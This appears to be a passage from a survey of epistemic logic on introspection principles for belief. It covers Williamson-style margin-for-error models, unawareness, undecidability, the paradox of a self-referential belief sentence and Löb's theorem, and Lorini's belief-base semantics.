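If Williamson is right, Stalnaker's system needs revision, because it assumes positive introspection for knowledge. Klein and colleagues investigate what happens to belief without this assumption. The result depends on whether we start from Stalnaker's axioms about knowledge and belief or from the definition of Bφ as ¬K¬Kφ, because the two are equivalent only if knowledge is positively introspective.

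Suppose we keep only the definition of belief, with a knowledge relation that is reflexive and directed. The tree model qualifies because its relation is symmetric, so any two worlds accessible from a third both access that third world. When the tree is 10 units tall, the woman leaves open that it is 9. If it were 9, she would know that it is at most 10, so by the definition she believes that it is at most 10. She also leaves open that it is 11, so she believes that it is at least 10. But there is no height at which she would know that it is exactly 10, so she does not believe that it is. Her beliefs are no longer closed under conjunction. Klein and colleagues prove the same point with a four-world model, and note that both introspection principles for belief also fail in this logic.

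Another defect of the tree model as an account of belief is that it rules out false beliefs. If she believes φ by Stalnaker's definition, then she would know φ at some height she leaves open. Because the accessibility relation is symmetric, the actual height is accessible from that one, so φ is true. Combining Stalnaker's definition with a margin for error while allowing false beliefs therefore requires a relation that is not symmetric.

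An agent of this kind still has some coherence in her beliefs, since she never believes Moore's sentence, "p, but I don't believe p". If she did, there would be an accessible world where she knew the whole sentence. In that world she would know p and therefore believe it, but by the truth axiom she would also not believe it. Klein and colleagues show that a complete set of axioms for this logic needs infinitely many conditions of this type, each stronger than the last.

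These conditions do not make the beliefs reasonable. In another of their examples, a company will hire two of its n applicants, and an agent believes of each applicant that he will be hired. The logic permits this because any two of these beliefs can be true together. However the agent distributes her confidence, she must give at least one applicant a chance of no more than 2/n. With 100 applicants, she believes something that she considers at most 2% likely. So the definition cannot capture belief as high probability, let alone as certainty.

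If we instead keep Stalnaker's axioms and remove only positive introspection for knowledge, the logic of belief is still exactly KD45. Bφ still implies KBφ, and since the agent believes what she knows, BBφ follows. Similarly, ¬Bφ implies K¬Bφ, and therefore B¬Bφ. Neither step requires her to know that she knows something. But the axioms assume that she always knows what she believes, which is more than the introspection principles for belief require, so appealing to them won't persuade anyone who doubts those principles.

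In such a system, an agent can know something and believe that she knows it without knowing that she knows it. Consider a model with four worlds, w, u, x and v. For belief, every world accesses only v. For knowledge, w accesses itself, u and v; u accesses itself, x and v; x accesses itself and v; and v accesses only itself. All of Stalnaker's axioms hold except positive introspection for knowledge. Suppose p is false only at x. The agent knows p at w but not at u, so at w she does not know that she knows it. She still believes at w that she knows p, because she knows it at v, the only world compatible with her beliefs.

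## Arguments for and against introspective belief

Stalnaker's axioms include the assumption that an agent knows what she believes, so an argument for introspection needs other premises. Philosophers have usually argued from what it is to have a belief or from how people find out what they believe. Both kinds of argument support axiom 4, Bφ → BBφ, better than axiom 5, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ.

### Saying what one believes

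Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will take another route, be surprised to see cars on the bridge, and say yes if a friend asks whether she thinks it is closed. On the constitutive view, being ready to ascribe the belief to herself is part of having it, just as being ready to take another route is. Caie cites Sydney Shoemaker as defending positive introspection on these grounds, at least in certain cases.

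Shoemaker imagines a rational woman who has the concept of belief but can discover her own beliefs only as a stranger would, by watching what she does. She would see that it is absurd to say "the bridge is closed, but I don't believe it", and that whenever she is entitled to say that the bridge is closed, she may as well add that she believes it. Before long she would talk and plan as everyone else does. Shoemaker concludes that she lacks nothing that other people have, and that a rational person with the concept of belief cannot be blind to her own beliefs in this way.

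The argument infers second-order beliefs from behaviour. A critic who thinks self-knowledge is a kind of inner perception can say that the woman only acts as if she had the second-order belief. But then the critic should explain why her detour is good evidence that she believes the bridge is closed.

The other argument is based on how people find out what they believe. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that to answer whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same facts as I would to answer whether there will be one. Das and Salow's holidaymaker found out what she knew in a similar way, by the rule "if p, believe that you know p". The rule for belief, "if p, believe that you believe p", is safer because anyone who even tries to follow it already believes p, so her conclusion about herself is true. Mr Magoo's poor eyesight may prevent him from knowing that he knows how tall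 a tree is, but it cannot make him wrong about what he believes.

However, Evans's method shows what people can do when the question comes up, whereas axiom 4 implies that they have the second-order belief even if the question never comes up. This difference disappears if we count a person as believing whatever she would immediately accept on considering it. The method is also limited because considering a question can change the answer. Someone who is asked whether she believes that Lisbon is west of Dublin may work it out on the spot and correctly report a belief she did not have a minute earlier.

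Neither argument extends easily to axiom 5. Someone who considers p and concludes that it is false can infer that she does not believe p, provided that she is consistent. But suppose she wonders whether the number of trees in a park is even and reaches no conclusion. To infer that she has no belief either way, she has to notice that she has reached no conclusion, which is a fact about her and not about the trees. The constitutive view does not help either. Being ready to ascribe a belief to oneself can be part of having that belief, but it is hard to see how anything similar could be part of merely lacking one.

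### Beliefs that people hide from themselves

A man who has been ill cancels his holiday, rewrites his will and stops opening letters from the hospital, but sincerely tells everyone that he is cured. The natural explanation is that he believes the illness has returned but does not believe that he believes it, in which case axiom 4 fails for him.

A defender of the axiom can deny that the man really believes it, since he has only some of the dispositions that make up the belief. This saves axiom 4 by raising the standard for belief, but then we cannot explain the new will in the obvious way, by saying that he believes it. Another reply uses Lewis's division of the mind into fragments. One fragment guides the man's plans and another guides his conversation, and each could satisfy axiom 4 by itself. But then the fragment that guides his plans must contain a belief about its own beliefs, and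 nothing he does suggests that it does.

Some believers may also lack the means to form second-order beliefs. A dog that hears keys in the door seems to believe that someone is home, though it probably has no concept of belief. People have the concept, but axiom 4 requires belief at every level. Elliott (2018) points out in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* that a person may have every concept in a very long sentence of the form "I believe that he believes that I believe…" but need more neurons to think it than a human brain could hold. Convictions also often fade gradually, which creates borderline cases of belief. Caie thinks that Williamson's arguments, which rest on how finely we can discriminate, seriously challenge both introspection principles for actual agents.

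These objections matter little if the logic describes idealised believers, because choosing axioms is then only choosing an idealisation. Caie doubts that any one choice has much greater theoretical importance than all the others, so we are free to study agents who never deceive themselves and have unlimited cognitive capacity. If the logic instead describes how agents ought to believe, the man with the unopened letters does seem to fall short of what rationality requires, but the dog does not.

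An objection applies to idealised belief only if it still holds for an agent who is honest, has enough time and reasons perfectly, or if it shows that these idealisations are incompatible. The objections to axiom 5 come closer to meeting this standard.

### Never having thought of it

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a man who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wants. They take the case from Hart, who made this oversight himself. The man does not believe that the regulations forbid his driveway. By axiom 5, he believes that he lacks this belief. But to believe that, he would have to think about the regulations, which he has never done.

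*Awareness* (Schipper 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In a more extreme case from Elliott, Iggy belongs to a tribe that has had no contact with outsiders for hundreds of years, and he has no concept of a kangaroo. He has no opinion about how far north the eastern grey kangaroo lives, but he isn't agnostic about it either, because he can suspend judgement only on a question he can consider.

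Of the two cases, only Iggy's is a counterexample to axiom 5 for an ideal reasoner. The man with the driveway has the concepts he needs, so with enough time and care he would have thought of the regulations. More time, memory or skill in logic would not help Iggy, because reasoning with the concepts he has will never produce the one he lacks.

Such counterexamples are easy to overlook because nobody can find one in her own present thoughts. Dekel and colleagues consider a doctor who, fifty years earlier, was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, because the question would have made her aware of the possibility. Whenever we test axiom 5 by asking ourselves whether we believe some p, we are already thinking about p, so the axiom seems to hold.

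Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) introduced a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* sets out the models. Each world w has a set R(w) of accessible worlds and a set A(w) of sentences the agent is aware of there. She implicitly believes φ at w if φ is true at every world in R(w). She explicitly believes φ if she implicitly believes it and φ is in A(w).

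Negative introspection can fail for a person's explicit beliefs even when the accessibility relation is transitive and Euclidean, so that his implicit beliefs satisfy axioms 4 and 5. Suppose that q, "the regulations forbid the driveway", is not in A(w), the set of sentences a man is aware of at world w. He does not explicitly believe q. He also does not explicitly believe that he lacks this belief, because someone who is unaware of q is unaware of any sentence that contains it.

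Negative introspection does hold for sentences that the agent is aware of, under two conditions. She must be aware of the same sentences in every accessible world, and if she is aware of φ, she must also be aware of the sentence "I do not explicitly believe φ". Suppose that she is aware of φ but does not explicitly believe it. Then she does not implicitly believe φ either. By Euclideanness, she does not implicitly believe it in any accessible world, so she does not explicitly believe it in any of them. She therefore implicitly believes that she does not explicitly believe φ, and since she is aware of this sentence, she explicitly believes it too. (Giordani states the result without restricting it to sentences she is aware of, but it needs the restriction.)

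*Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes the same restriction for knowledge in Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's model. There, an agent who does not know φ knows that she does not know it only if she is aware of φ. A weaker principle holds without exception. If she does not know φ, and does not know that she does not know it, then she does not know this second fact either.

### Why dropping axiom 5 is not enough

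Since unawareness conflicts with negative introspection, we might hope to represent it by an ordinary Kripke model whose relation is not Euclidean. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at dogs. One night both are silent, and Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and draws no conclusion.

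| World | Intruder | Sound | Worlds Watson leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a human | barking | a |
| b | a dog | howling | b |
| c | none | silence | a, b, c |

At c, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he leaves open a, where he would know it. So he appears to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

Dekel and colleagues prove that models of this kind cannot represent unawareness, whatever the accessibility relation. Let Uφ mean that the agent is unaware of φ. They make three assumptions:

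- Uφ → (¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬Kφ): if she is unaware of φ, she neither knows φ nor knows that she does not know it.
- ¬KUφ: she never knows, of a particular φ, that she is unaware of it.
- Uφ → UUφ: if she is unaware of φ, she is unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose that Uφ is true at some world. Then UUφ is also true there, by the last assumption. The first assumption, with Uφ in place of φ, therefore gives ¬K¬KUφ. But ¬KUφ is true at every world, by the middle assumption, and in a Kripke model the agent knows whatever is true at every world. So K¬KUφ is true, which is a contradiction. The agent is therefore never unaware of anything.

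The proof assumes nothing about the accessibility relation between worlds. If we define unawareness of φ as having no knowledge of φ at any level, the assumption that fails in Watson's case is Uφ → UUφ. He is then unaware of the human intruder but aware that he is unaware of it, which makes little sense.

Even if the agent need not know what is true at every world, the same assumptions imply that if her knowledge is closed under consequence and she is unaware of something, she knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues find a less trivial model when they drop both principles, but they rule it out by adding the modest requirement that anyone who is aware of φ knows that φ implies φ. An agent who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything.

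We can replace K with B throughout the proof, but the assumption ¬KUφ then becomes ¬BUφ, which is harder to justify. Dekel and colleagues defend ¬KUφ by arguing that an agent who knew she was unaware of φ would have to be unaware of it, yet knowing this would make her aware of φ. The same argument doesn't rule out believing that one is unaware of φ, because a belief can be false. But an agent must be thinking of φ to have this belief, so the belief is false, and an ideal agent would presumably notice that.

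Dekel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to these models' use of worlds as both the theorist's and the agent's descriptions of how things might be. If the agent has never thought of φ, her descriptions should leave it out, so one solution is to add incomplete worlds in which φ is neither true nor false. Fagin and Halpern instead avoid the contradiction with awareness sets. In their models, an agent need not explicitly believe everything that is true at all worlds, because she may be unaware of some of it.

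Defenders of axiom 5 can also say that B was only ever meant to represent implicit belief. Elliott does not object to this reading but questions its usefulness for some purposes. Two people might have mental maps of Australia that look alike, except that only one map's key includes a symbol for kangaroos. The symbol appears nowhere on either map itself. The person whose key includes it represents Australia as having no kangaroos, whereas the other person's map leaves the matter open. Information cannot help someone reason or decide if they lack the concepts to express it. The man with the driveway may implicitly believe that he has no belief about the regulations, but this will never prompt him to call the city.

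The more general thought that there must be something he has not considered could prompt him. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo (2018) add quantifiers to Fagin and Halpern's logic so that an agent can explicitly know that there is a fact she is unaware of, without knowing this about any particular fact. With these quantifiers, however, no procedure can decide which sentences of the logic are valid.

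### What does not follow from a theory

Someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic and understand a theorem but still wonder whether it is true, because they have not yet deduced it. Giordani concludes that explicit belief is more than implicit belief together with awareness. An ideal reasoner would have deduced the theorem, but axiom 5 also requires her to recognise what she *cannot* deduce, which is a different kind of task.

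Suppose that an agent believes exactly what follows from a first-order theory, one with quantifiers such as "every number" and "some number". She can search through all proofs in order of length. If φ follows from the theory, she will eventually find a proof and can then add the belief that she believes φ. If φ does not follow, her search may never end, and her failure to find a proof by any given stage does not show that there isn't one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case whether one first-order sentence follows from others.

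A better search method would not help. Suppose a machine can list everything an agent believes, including her beliefs about herself, and that these beliefs satisfy D, 4 and 5. We can then find out whether she believes φ by waiting until either φ or ¬Bφ appears on the list.

1. One of them must appear. If she does not believe φ, she believes ¬Bφ by axiom 5.
2. They cannot both appear. If she believes φ, she believes Bφ by axiom 4, so by axiom D she does not believe ¬Bφ.

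The machine can therefore decide, for every sentence, whether she believes it. But a set of beliefs that is consistent, includes elementary arithmetic and contains all its own first-order consequences is provably undecidable, so no computer could have her beliefs if they meet these conditions. Axiom 4 does not cause this problem, since a machine can add Bφ to the list whenever φ appears.

The argument depends on the strength of the theory. Suppose all her beliefs follow from a finite list of sentences of propositional logic, such as p → q and q → s. She can use a truth table to check whether s follows. In the row where p, q and s are all false, both sentences on her list are true, so s does not follow and she can conclude that she does not believe it. A table for n atomic sentences has 2ⁿ rows. For n = 300 that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe,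 but an idealised agent has time to check them.

The list may even include sentences about what agents believe. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song study a logic of explicit belief, implicit belief and awareness in which satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, so a procedure can decide whether an implicit belief follows from a finite list of explicit ones. Some first-order theories are also decidable, including the theory of the natural numbers with addition but not multiplication.

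Another reply distinguishes what the agent has concluded so far from what follows from her theory. If she has drawn only finitely many conclusions, she can check that φ is not among them. Undecidability is therefore a problem for negative introspection about implicit belief, and unawareness is a problem for negative introspection about explicit belief, so changing the interpretation of B to avoid one objection raises the other. Neither objection to axiom 5 applies to an agent who grasps every atomic sentence in the language and reasons from a finite propositional list. This is a small range of cases, but it includes most of the examples logicians use to illustrate KD45.

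### A sentence about not being believed

Unawareness and undecidability both leave KD45 consistent, and only cast doubt on who could satisfy it. A sentence that refers to itself threatens consistency.

Let λ be the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true". Caie reports that Tyler Burge introduced such sentences into the modern literature in 1978 and attributed the paradox to the medieval logician Jean Buridan. Anyone who understands λ can see that it is true if and only if she does not believe it. So suppose that an agent believes λ ↔ ¬Bλ and her beliefs satisfy KD45. In the first case, she does not believe λ.

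1. ¬Bλ, by assumption.
2. B¬Bλ, from 1 by axiom 5.
3. Bλ, from 2, since she believes λ ↔ ¬Bλ.

Line 3 contradicts line 1, so she must believe λ after all.

4. Bλ, from the contradiction between 1 and 3.
5. B¬Bλ, from 4, since she believes λ ↔ ¬Bλ.
6. BBλ, from 4 by axiom 4.
7. ¬B¬Bλ, from 6 by axiom D.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so no such agent is possible.

Caie gives the same argument but goes from line 1 to line 3 by closure under consequence alone. Closure is not quite enough, because ¬Bλ can be true without the agent believing it, and axiom 5 is what provides that belief. Giving up axiom 5 would not solve the problem, however, if she believes that her beliefs satisfy D and 4. She could then work through lines 4 to 7 herself, conclude that she does not believe λ, and so come to believe λ.

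Caie's model shows that an agent without introspection can be consistent. Two worlds, w and v, access only each other, and λ is true at w and false at v. At w she does not believe λ but believes that she does, so axiom 5 fails there. At v she believes λ but believes that she does not, so axiom 4 fails there. The biconditional λ ↔ ¬Bλ is true at both worlds, so she believes it at both, and she has no contradictory beliefs at either.

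Since λ is equivalent to ¬Bλ, it is also equivalent to λ ∧ ¬Bλ, which has the form of Moore's sentence. Ordinary Moorean sentences are less of a problem. If someone tells an introspective agent "it's raining and you don't believe it", she comes to believe that it is raining, and the sentence is no longer true. This is awkward for theories of belief revision that require an agent to believe whatever she has just learned. But Caie notes that she can consistently believe a dated version, that it was raining at noon and she did not believe it then. She can also refrain from believing a Moorean sentence. But refraining from believing λ makes λ true, and if she is introspective, she can tell that it does.

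### Löb's theorem and provability

The trouble arises even without the phrase "this sentence", because Gödel showed how to imitate it in arithmetic. If we number the sentences of a language and treat belief as a property of those numbers, then for any condition there is a sentence that provably holds if and only if that sentence itself meets the condition. An agent who believes elementary arithmetic will therefore believe λ ↔ ¬Bλ for some arithmetical sentence λ.

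Martin Löb used a similar sentence in 1955 to prove a theorem about provability, and his proof also works for belief. Suppose the agent believes arithmetic and all the consequences of her beliefs, satisfies axiom 4, and believes whatever we can prove from these assumptions. For any φ, there is a sentence ψ such that she believes ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ). Suppose also that she trusts herself about φ, meaning she believes Bφ → φ.

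1. Bψ → B(Bψ → φ), since she believes the equivalence.
2. Bψ → BBψ, by axiom 4.
3. Bψ → Bφ, from 1 and 2 by closure.
4. B(Bψ → Bφ), from 3, since she believes what we can prove.
5. B(Bφ → φ), by assumption.
6. B(Bψ → φ), from 4 and 5 by closure.
7. Bψ, from 6, since she believes the equivalence.
8. Bφ, from 3 and 7.

She can therefore trust herself about φ only if she already believes φ. Axiom 5 makes a KD45 agent believe Bφ → φ for every φ, so she believes every φ, including 0 = 1. Axiom D leads to the same result. It makes it provable that she does not believe 0 = 1, so she believes that she does not, and therefore believes the conditional "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". In 1980 Richmond Thomason used reasoning of this kind to argue against treating belief as a property of sentences.

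When Bφ means "φ is provable in Peano arithmetic", the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, positive introspection (axiom 4) holds but negative introspection (axiom 5) fails. Axiom 4 holds because a machine can check a proof step by step, and the theory can prove that the check succeeds. Axiom 5 fails for every sentence that is not provable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if Peano arithmetic proved that some φ is unprovable, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot do this unless it is inconsistent.

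The same conflict appears in frames. Löb's principle, B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ, is valid on exactly the frames that are transitive and have no endless path of arrows. In a Euclidean frame, any accessible world accesses itself, and following that arrow repeatedly gives an endless path. So a Euclidean frame validates Löb's principle only if it has no arrows, in which case the agent believes everything.

### Ways out of the paradox

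The argument is blocked in a Kripke model because λ expresses no proposition there. Belief in such a model is an operator on propositions, which are sets of worlds, so λ would have to express a set containing exactly the worlds where the agent does not believe that set. In a KD45 frame, she believes a set when it contains the whole cluster of worlds she leaves open. If the set contained the whole cluster, she would believe it at every world in the cluster, so none of those worlds could belong to it. If it did not contain the whole cluster, she would not believe it at any of those worlds, so all of them would belong to it. Both cases are contradictory, so no such set exists.

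This explains why KD45 is consistent, but it does not get rid of λ. Caie's version already treats belief as an operator and produces the paradox with a truth predicate and a name for the sentence, so a language must also lack one of these to avoid the paradox. English has both, and English speakers seem to understand λ well enough to reason about it. If we say that λ expresses no proposition, we need to explain what they understand.

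A second way out is to weaken the logic. Caie has shown elsewhere that with weaker rules for words such as "not" and "or", an agent can entertain λ and still be consistent, closed under consequence and introspective in both ways. He adds that the change would be ad hoc without independent support, and that it is controversial whether such support exists. We could instead keep classical logic and let the agent overlook some consequences of her beliefs, which blocks the steps to lines 3 and 5 of the paradox. Actual believers certainly do overlook consequences. Giordani mentions Frege, who explicitly believed his Basic Law V before anyone discovered that it leads to a contradiction. But we would have to give up Kripke models as a description of explicit belief, and an agent who reasoned perfectly except where a paradox would arise would be hard to take seriously as an ideal.

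The most constructive proposal makes introspection approximate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The program treats these probabilities as prices for bets and sets them so that no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The program can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In the long run, if today's probability for φ is comfortably above 90%, the program also assigns, on the same day, a probability close to 1 to the statement that its probability for φ is above 90%. The same holds for "below" when the probability is comfortably below 90%. There is no such guarantee when the probability is very close to 90%. The required margin shrinks towards zero as the days pass but never disappears. Undecidability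 doesn't prevent this, because the statement is about the probability the program assigns today, which a finite computation can settle, and not about what follows from its axioms.

Let the program's version of λ be "today's probability for this sentence is below 90%". If the probability were well below 90%, the program would be almost certain that it was, and so almost certain of the sentence, which would put the probability above 90%. If it were well above 90%, the program would be almost certain that the sentence was false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability instead approaches 90%, where the program's introspection is too imprecise to show which side of 90% it is on. Suppose the program believes any sentence to which it gives a probability above 90%. Both introspection principles then eventually hold for sentences whose probability stays well away from 90%, but they can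 fail for this one.

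## Computing the accessibility relation from a belief base

The models so far begin with worlds and arrows. The only reason an agent leaves world v open but not world u is that whoever built the model drew an arrow to v and not to u. Moshe Vardi complained in 1986 that taking worlds as primitive gives us no intuition about what they are or where the set of them comes from, and *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence* (Galema, 2025) quotes him with approval. *In Praise of Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) similarly objects that Kripke models don't explain where an agent's accessible worlds come from, and that they are remote from the way an engineer would specify a robot or a conversational program.

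Kripke models can also be enormous. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) considers a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a pack of 50. A Kripke model of the game needs a world for each of the roughly 5.5 × 10²³ possible deals.

Lorini starts from each agent's belief base, the set of sentences she explicitly believes, and computes the accessibility relation from it. The accessible worlds are those where every sentence in her base is true.

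### States, contexts and implicit belief

Worlds in these models have parts, and Lorini calls them states. A state S consists of a belief base Bᵢ for each agent i and a set V of atomic sentences, which are the ones true at S. A model is a state together with a set of states U, the context. Three clauses do the rest of the work:

- △ᵢα ("agent i explicitly believes α") is true at S if and only if α is in Bᵢ.
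- S accesses S′ for agent i if and only if every formula in Bᵢ is true at S′.
- □ᵢφ ("agent i implicitly believes φ") is true at S if and only if φ is true at every state in U that S accesses for i.

The formulas in a belief base can contain △ but not □. Without this restriction the definition would be circular, because we need the truth values of the formulas in a base to find the accessible states, and we need the accessible states to find the truth value of a formula with □.

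Explicit belief obeys no logical laws. An agent whose base is {p, p → q} does not explicitly believe q, and one whose base is {p ∧ q} does not even explicitly believe q ∧ p. Logical omniscience affects only implicit belief (□), which represents what the agent could work out. Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic selected explicit beliefs from the implicit ones, whereas here the explicit beliefs come first. An agent's base can therefore contain both p and ¬p. Since no state makes both true, she then accesses no states and implicitly believes every formula.

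The context represents the agents' common ground. In *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, Lorini and Romero (2019) describe a belief base as private information and the common ground as public information, so an agent's implicit beliefs are what she can deduce from the two together. For example, if everyone takes for granted that nobody can be in Paris and Rome at once, we leave out of U every state where Ann is in both.

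Writers differ on whether the actual state must belong to the context U. Lorini did not require this in 2018, where the context stood for what the agents commonly believe, which may be false. Lorini's *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments* does require it, because its context stands for common knowledge. De Lima and colleagues point out that, for belief, the requirement does not affect which formulas are valid.

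If U contains every state, the agents share no information. An agent then implicitly believes a formula without □ exactly when it follows from her base by propositional logic, with each sentence of the form △ⱼβ treated as atomic. This is because an agent's base can be any set of formulas, so every assignment of truth values to the atomic sentences and the △-sentences matches some state.

### Ann, Bob and the flat tyre

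Lorini illustrates the definitions with a married couple, Ann (agent 1) and Bob (agent 2), and a bicycle. Let f be "Ann's tyre is flat", m "Bob mends the tyre" and c "Ann wants to cycle to work". All three are true at the actual state S. It is common ground that Bob can mend the tyre only if it is flat, so U is the set of all states where m → f is true. We begin with part of Ann's base and all of Bob's.

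| Agent | Formula in the base | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | f | The tyre is flat |
| Ann | △₂f | Bob believes that it is flat |
| Ann | △₂f → m | If Bob believes that it is flat, he will mend it |
| Bob | f | The tyre is flat |
| Bob | m | He will mend it |
| Bob | △₁△₂f | Ann believes that he believes that it is flat |
| Bob | △₁(△₂f → m) | Ann believes that if he believes this, he will mend it |

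Ann implicitly believes that Bob will mend the tyre, because △₂f and △₂f → m are both true at every state she considers possible, and so m is true at those states too. She does not explicitly believe it, because m is not in her base.

At every state S′ that Bob considers possible, Ann's base contains △₂f and △₂f → m. So m is true at every state that Ann considers possible at S′, and □₁m is true at S′. Hence □₂□₁m is true at S, so Bob implicitly believes that Ann implicitly believes that he will mend the tyre.

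He also implicitly believes that she believes the tyre is flat, although his base contains nothing about whether she does. This conclusion depends on the context. Every state that Ann would consider possible at S′ makes m true and, because it belongs to U, also makes f true. If U contained all states, Bob would have to allow that Ann might expect him to mend a tyre that is not flat.

In Lorini's full example, Ann also explicitly believes that Bob believes she does not want to cycle to work (△₂¬c), and that if he believes this, he will not mend the tyre (△₂¬c → ¬m). Her base now implies both m and ¬m, so she accesses no state and implicitly believes everything. This poorly describes someone with conflicting evidence about her husband's plans. Lorini therefore adds an operator for what an agent can deduce by focusing on part of her base, and defines an argument for φ as a minimal consistent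 set of her explicit beliefs from which φ follows. Ann then has one argument that Bob will mend the tyre and another that he won't.

### How reflexivity, transitivity and Euclideanness fail

All of Ann's first three beliefs are true, so before we add the other two she considers the actual state possible. Nothing in the definitions guarantees this, and they do not guarantee introspection either. One agent and one atomic sentence are enough to show it. Let p be "there is a party tonight", and write each state as a pair of the agent's base and the set of true atomic sentences. So ({p}, ∅) is the state where she explicitly believes that there is a party and there isn't one. Suppose U contains just these four states:

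| State | Accesses | p | □p | □□p | □¬□p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ({p}, ∅) | (∅, {p}) and ({p}, {p}) | false | true | false | false |
| (∅, {p}) | all four | true | false | false | false |
| (∅, ∅) | all four | false | false | false | false |
| ({p}, {p}) | (∅, {p}) and ({p}, {p}) | true | true | false | false |

The relation is not reflexive. The state ({p}, ∅) does not access itself, because the agent's belief base contains p and p is false in that state. Axiom T, □p → p, fails there because the agent believes p although it is false.

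The relation is not transitive either. ({p}, ∅) accesses (∅, {p}), because there is a party at that state. (∅, {p}) accesses every state, including (∅, ∅), because an empty base excludes nothing. But ({p}, ∅) does not access (∅, ∅), where there is no party. Positive introspection, □p → □□p, fails at ({p}, ∅), because she believes there is a party but leaves open a state where she has no opinion about it. It also fails at ({p}, {p}), where her belief is true, so the failure does not depend on her being mistaken about the party.

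The relation is not Euclidean, because (∅, ∅) accesses both ({p}, {p}) and itself, but ({p}, {p}) does not access (∅, ∅). Negative introspection, ¬□p → □¬□p, fails at (∅, ∅), because the agent does not believe that there is a party (p) but considers possible a state where she does.

In both failures of introspection, the agent is unsure about her own beliefs because her belief base can vary across the states she considers possible. An accessible state only has to make the formulas in her present base true. If the only formula in that base is p, any state where p is true is accessible, whatever her base contains at that state. De Lima and colleagues mention that one could require her base to be the same in all accessible states, though they do not impose this themselves.

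*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) observes that belief-base models and interpreted systems, an older kind of model from computer science, both compute accessibility from the description of a state, with a belief base taking the place of an agent's local state. In an interpreted system, however, one state accesses another when the agent's local state is the same in both, which gives S5. In a belief-base model, accessibility depends on comparing the agent's base at one state with the facts at another, and the resulting relation need not be reflexive, transitive or Euclidean.

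The agent can become more introspective by adding sentences about herself to her base, but each further level of introspection requires another sentence. Suppose that U contains every state. If her base is {p, △p}, then p is in her base at every accessible state, so she believes that she believes p. But one of those states is ({p}, {p}), where positive introspection fails, so she does not believe that she believes that she believes p.

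Negative introspection is harder to obtain. If her base is {¬△p}, she considers possible only states where p is not in her base. At some of these, however, her base contains p ∧ p, which implies p, so she believes p there. She therefore does not believe that □p is false. No finite, consistent base would give her this belief. Given any state where all the formulas in such a base are true, we can add to her base at that state a conjunction p ∧ p ∧ … ∧ p too long to appear in any of those formulas. They all remain true, so the new state is accessible, and she believes p at that state.

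Unlike a KD45 agent, she also does not believe that each of her beliefs is true. At (∅, ∅) she considers ({p}, ∅) possible, and in that state she wrongly believes that there is a party. So at (∅, ∅) she does not believe □p → p.

### Global consistency and belief correctness

Lorini and Romero study two restrictions on these models. The weaker one, global consistency, requires each agent to have access to at least one state in U from the actual state and from every state in U. This makes the relation serial, so axiom D is valid.

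A base can be consistent in itself and still fail to be globally consistent, because it conflicts with the common ground. If p is false throughout U, an agent with the base {p} accesses nothing in U. A less obvious example is the base {△p, △¬p}, held by an agent who thinks she explicitly believes both p and its negation. Both formulas are true at some states, but her base at each of those states contains p and ¬p, so she accesses nothing from there. Global consistency keeps such states out of U, so no state in U satisfies the original base, and it is excluded too.

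As in ordinary Kripke models, consistency does not exclude belief in Moore's sentence. Suppose it is common ground that any party would surprise her, so that if there is one, she does not believe there is. This removes ({p}, {p}) from the four states. The remaining three all access (∅, {p}), so global consistency holds. At ({p}, ∅) she considers only (∅, {p}) possible, and in that state there is a party but she does not believe there is. She therefore implicitly believes "there is a party tonight, but I don't believe there is". A person in her position would more likely conclude that there is no party after all, or that it is no longer a surprise, but to reach either conclusion she would have to notice that she believes there is a party.

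The stronger restriction, belief correctness, requires that the actual state belong to U and that every state in U access itself for every agent. Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, shows that this is equivalent to requiring that the actual state be in U and that, at each state in U, every formula in every agent's base be true. Axiom T is then valid, and so is D, since a state that accesses itself accesses something. Lorini and Romero call correct belief "knowledge".

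Belief correctness does not guarantee introspection. If we remove only ({p}, ∅) from the four states, every remaining base is correct and the relation is reflexive. But the relation is still not transitive, because ({p}, {p}) accesses (∅, {p}) and (∅, {p}) accesses (∅, ∅), but ({p}, {p}) does not access (∅, ∅). So at ({p}, {p}) the agent knows that there is a party without knowing that she knows it. She lacks this further knowledge because she has no information about what is in her own base, whereas Williamson's observer lacked such knowledge because of her poor eyesight.

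### The basic axioms

Lorini calls the logic of these models the Logic of Doxastic Attitudes. Without either restriction, it consists of the minimal system K, with □ᵢ in place of B, and one further axiom:

- △ᵢα → □ᵢα: whoever explicitly believes α implicitly believes it.

This axiom, which connects the two kinds of belief, is valid because any α in an agent's base is true by definition at every state she accesses. The converse fails, since Ann implicitly believed that Bob would mend the tyre without believing it explicitly. Lorini and Romero report that these principles are sound and complete, and that adding D or T gives a complete logic for the models with global consistency or belief correctness, respectively.

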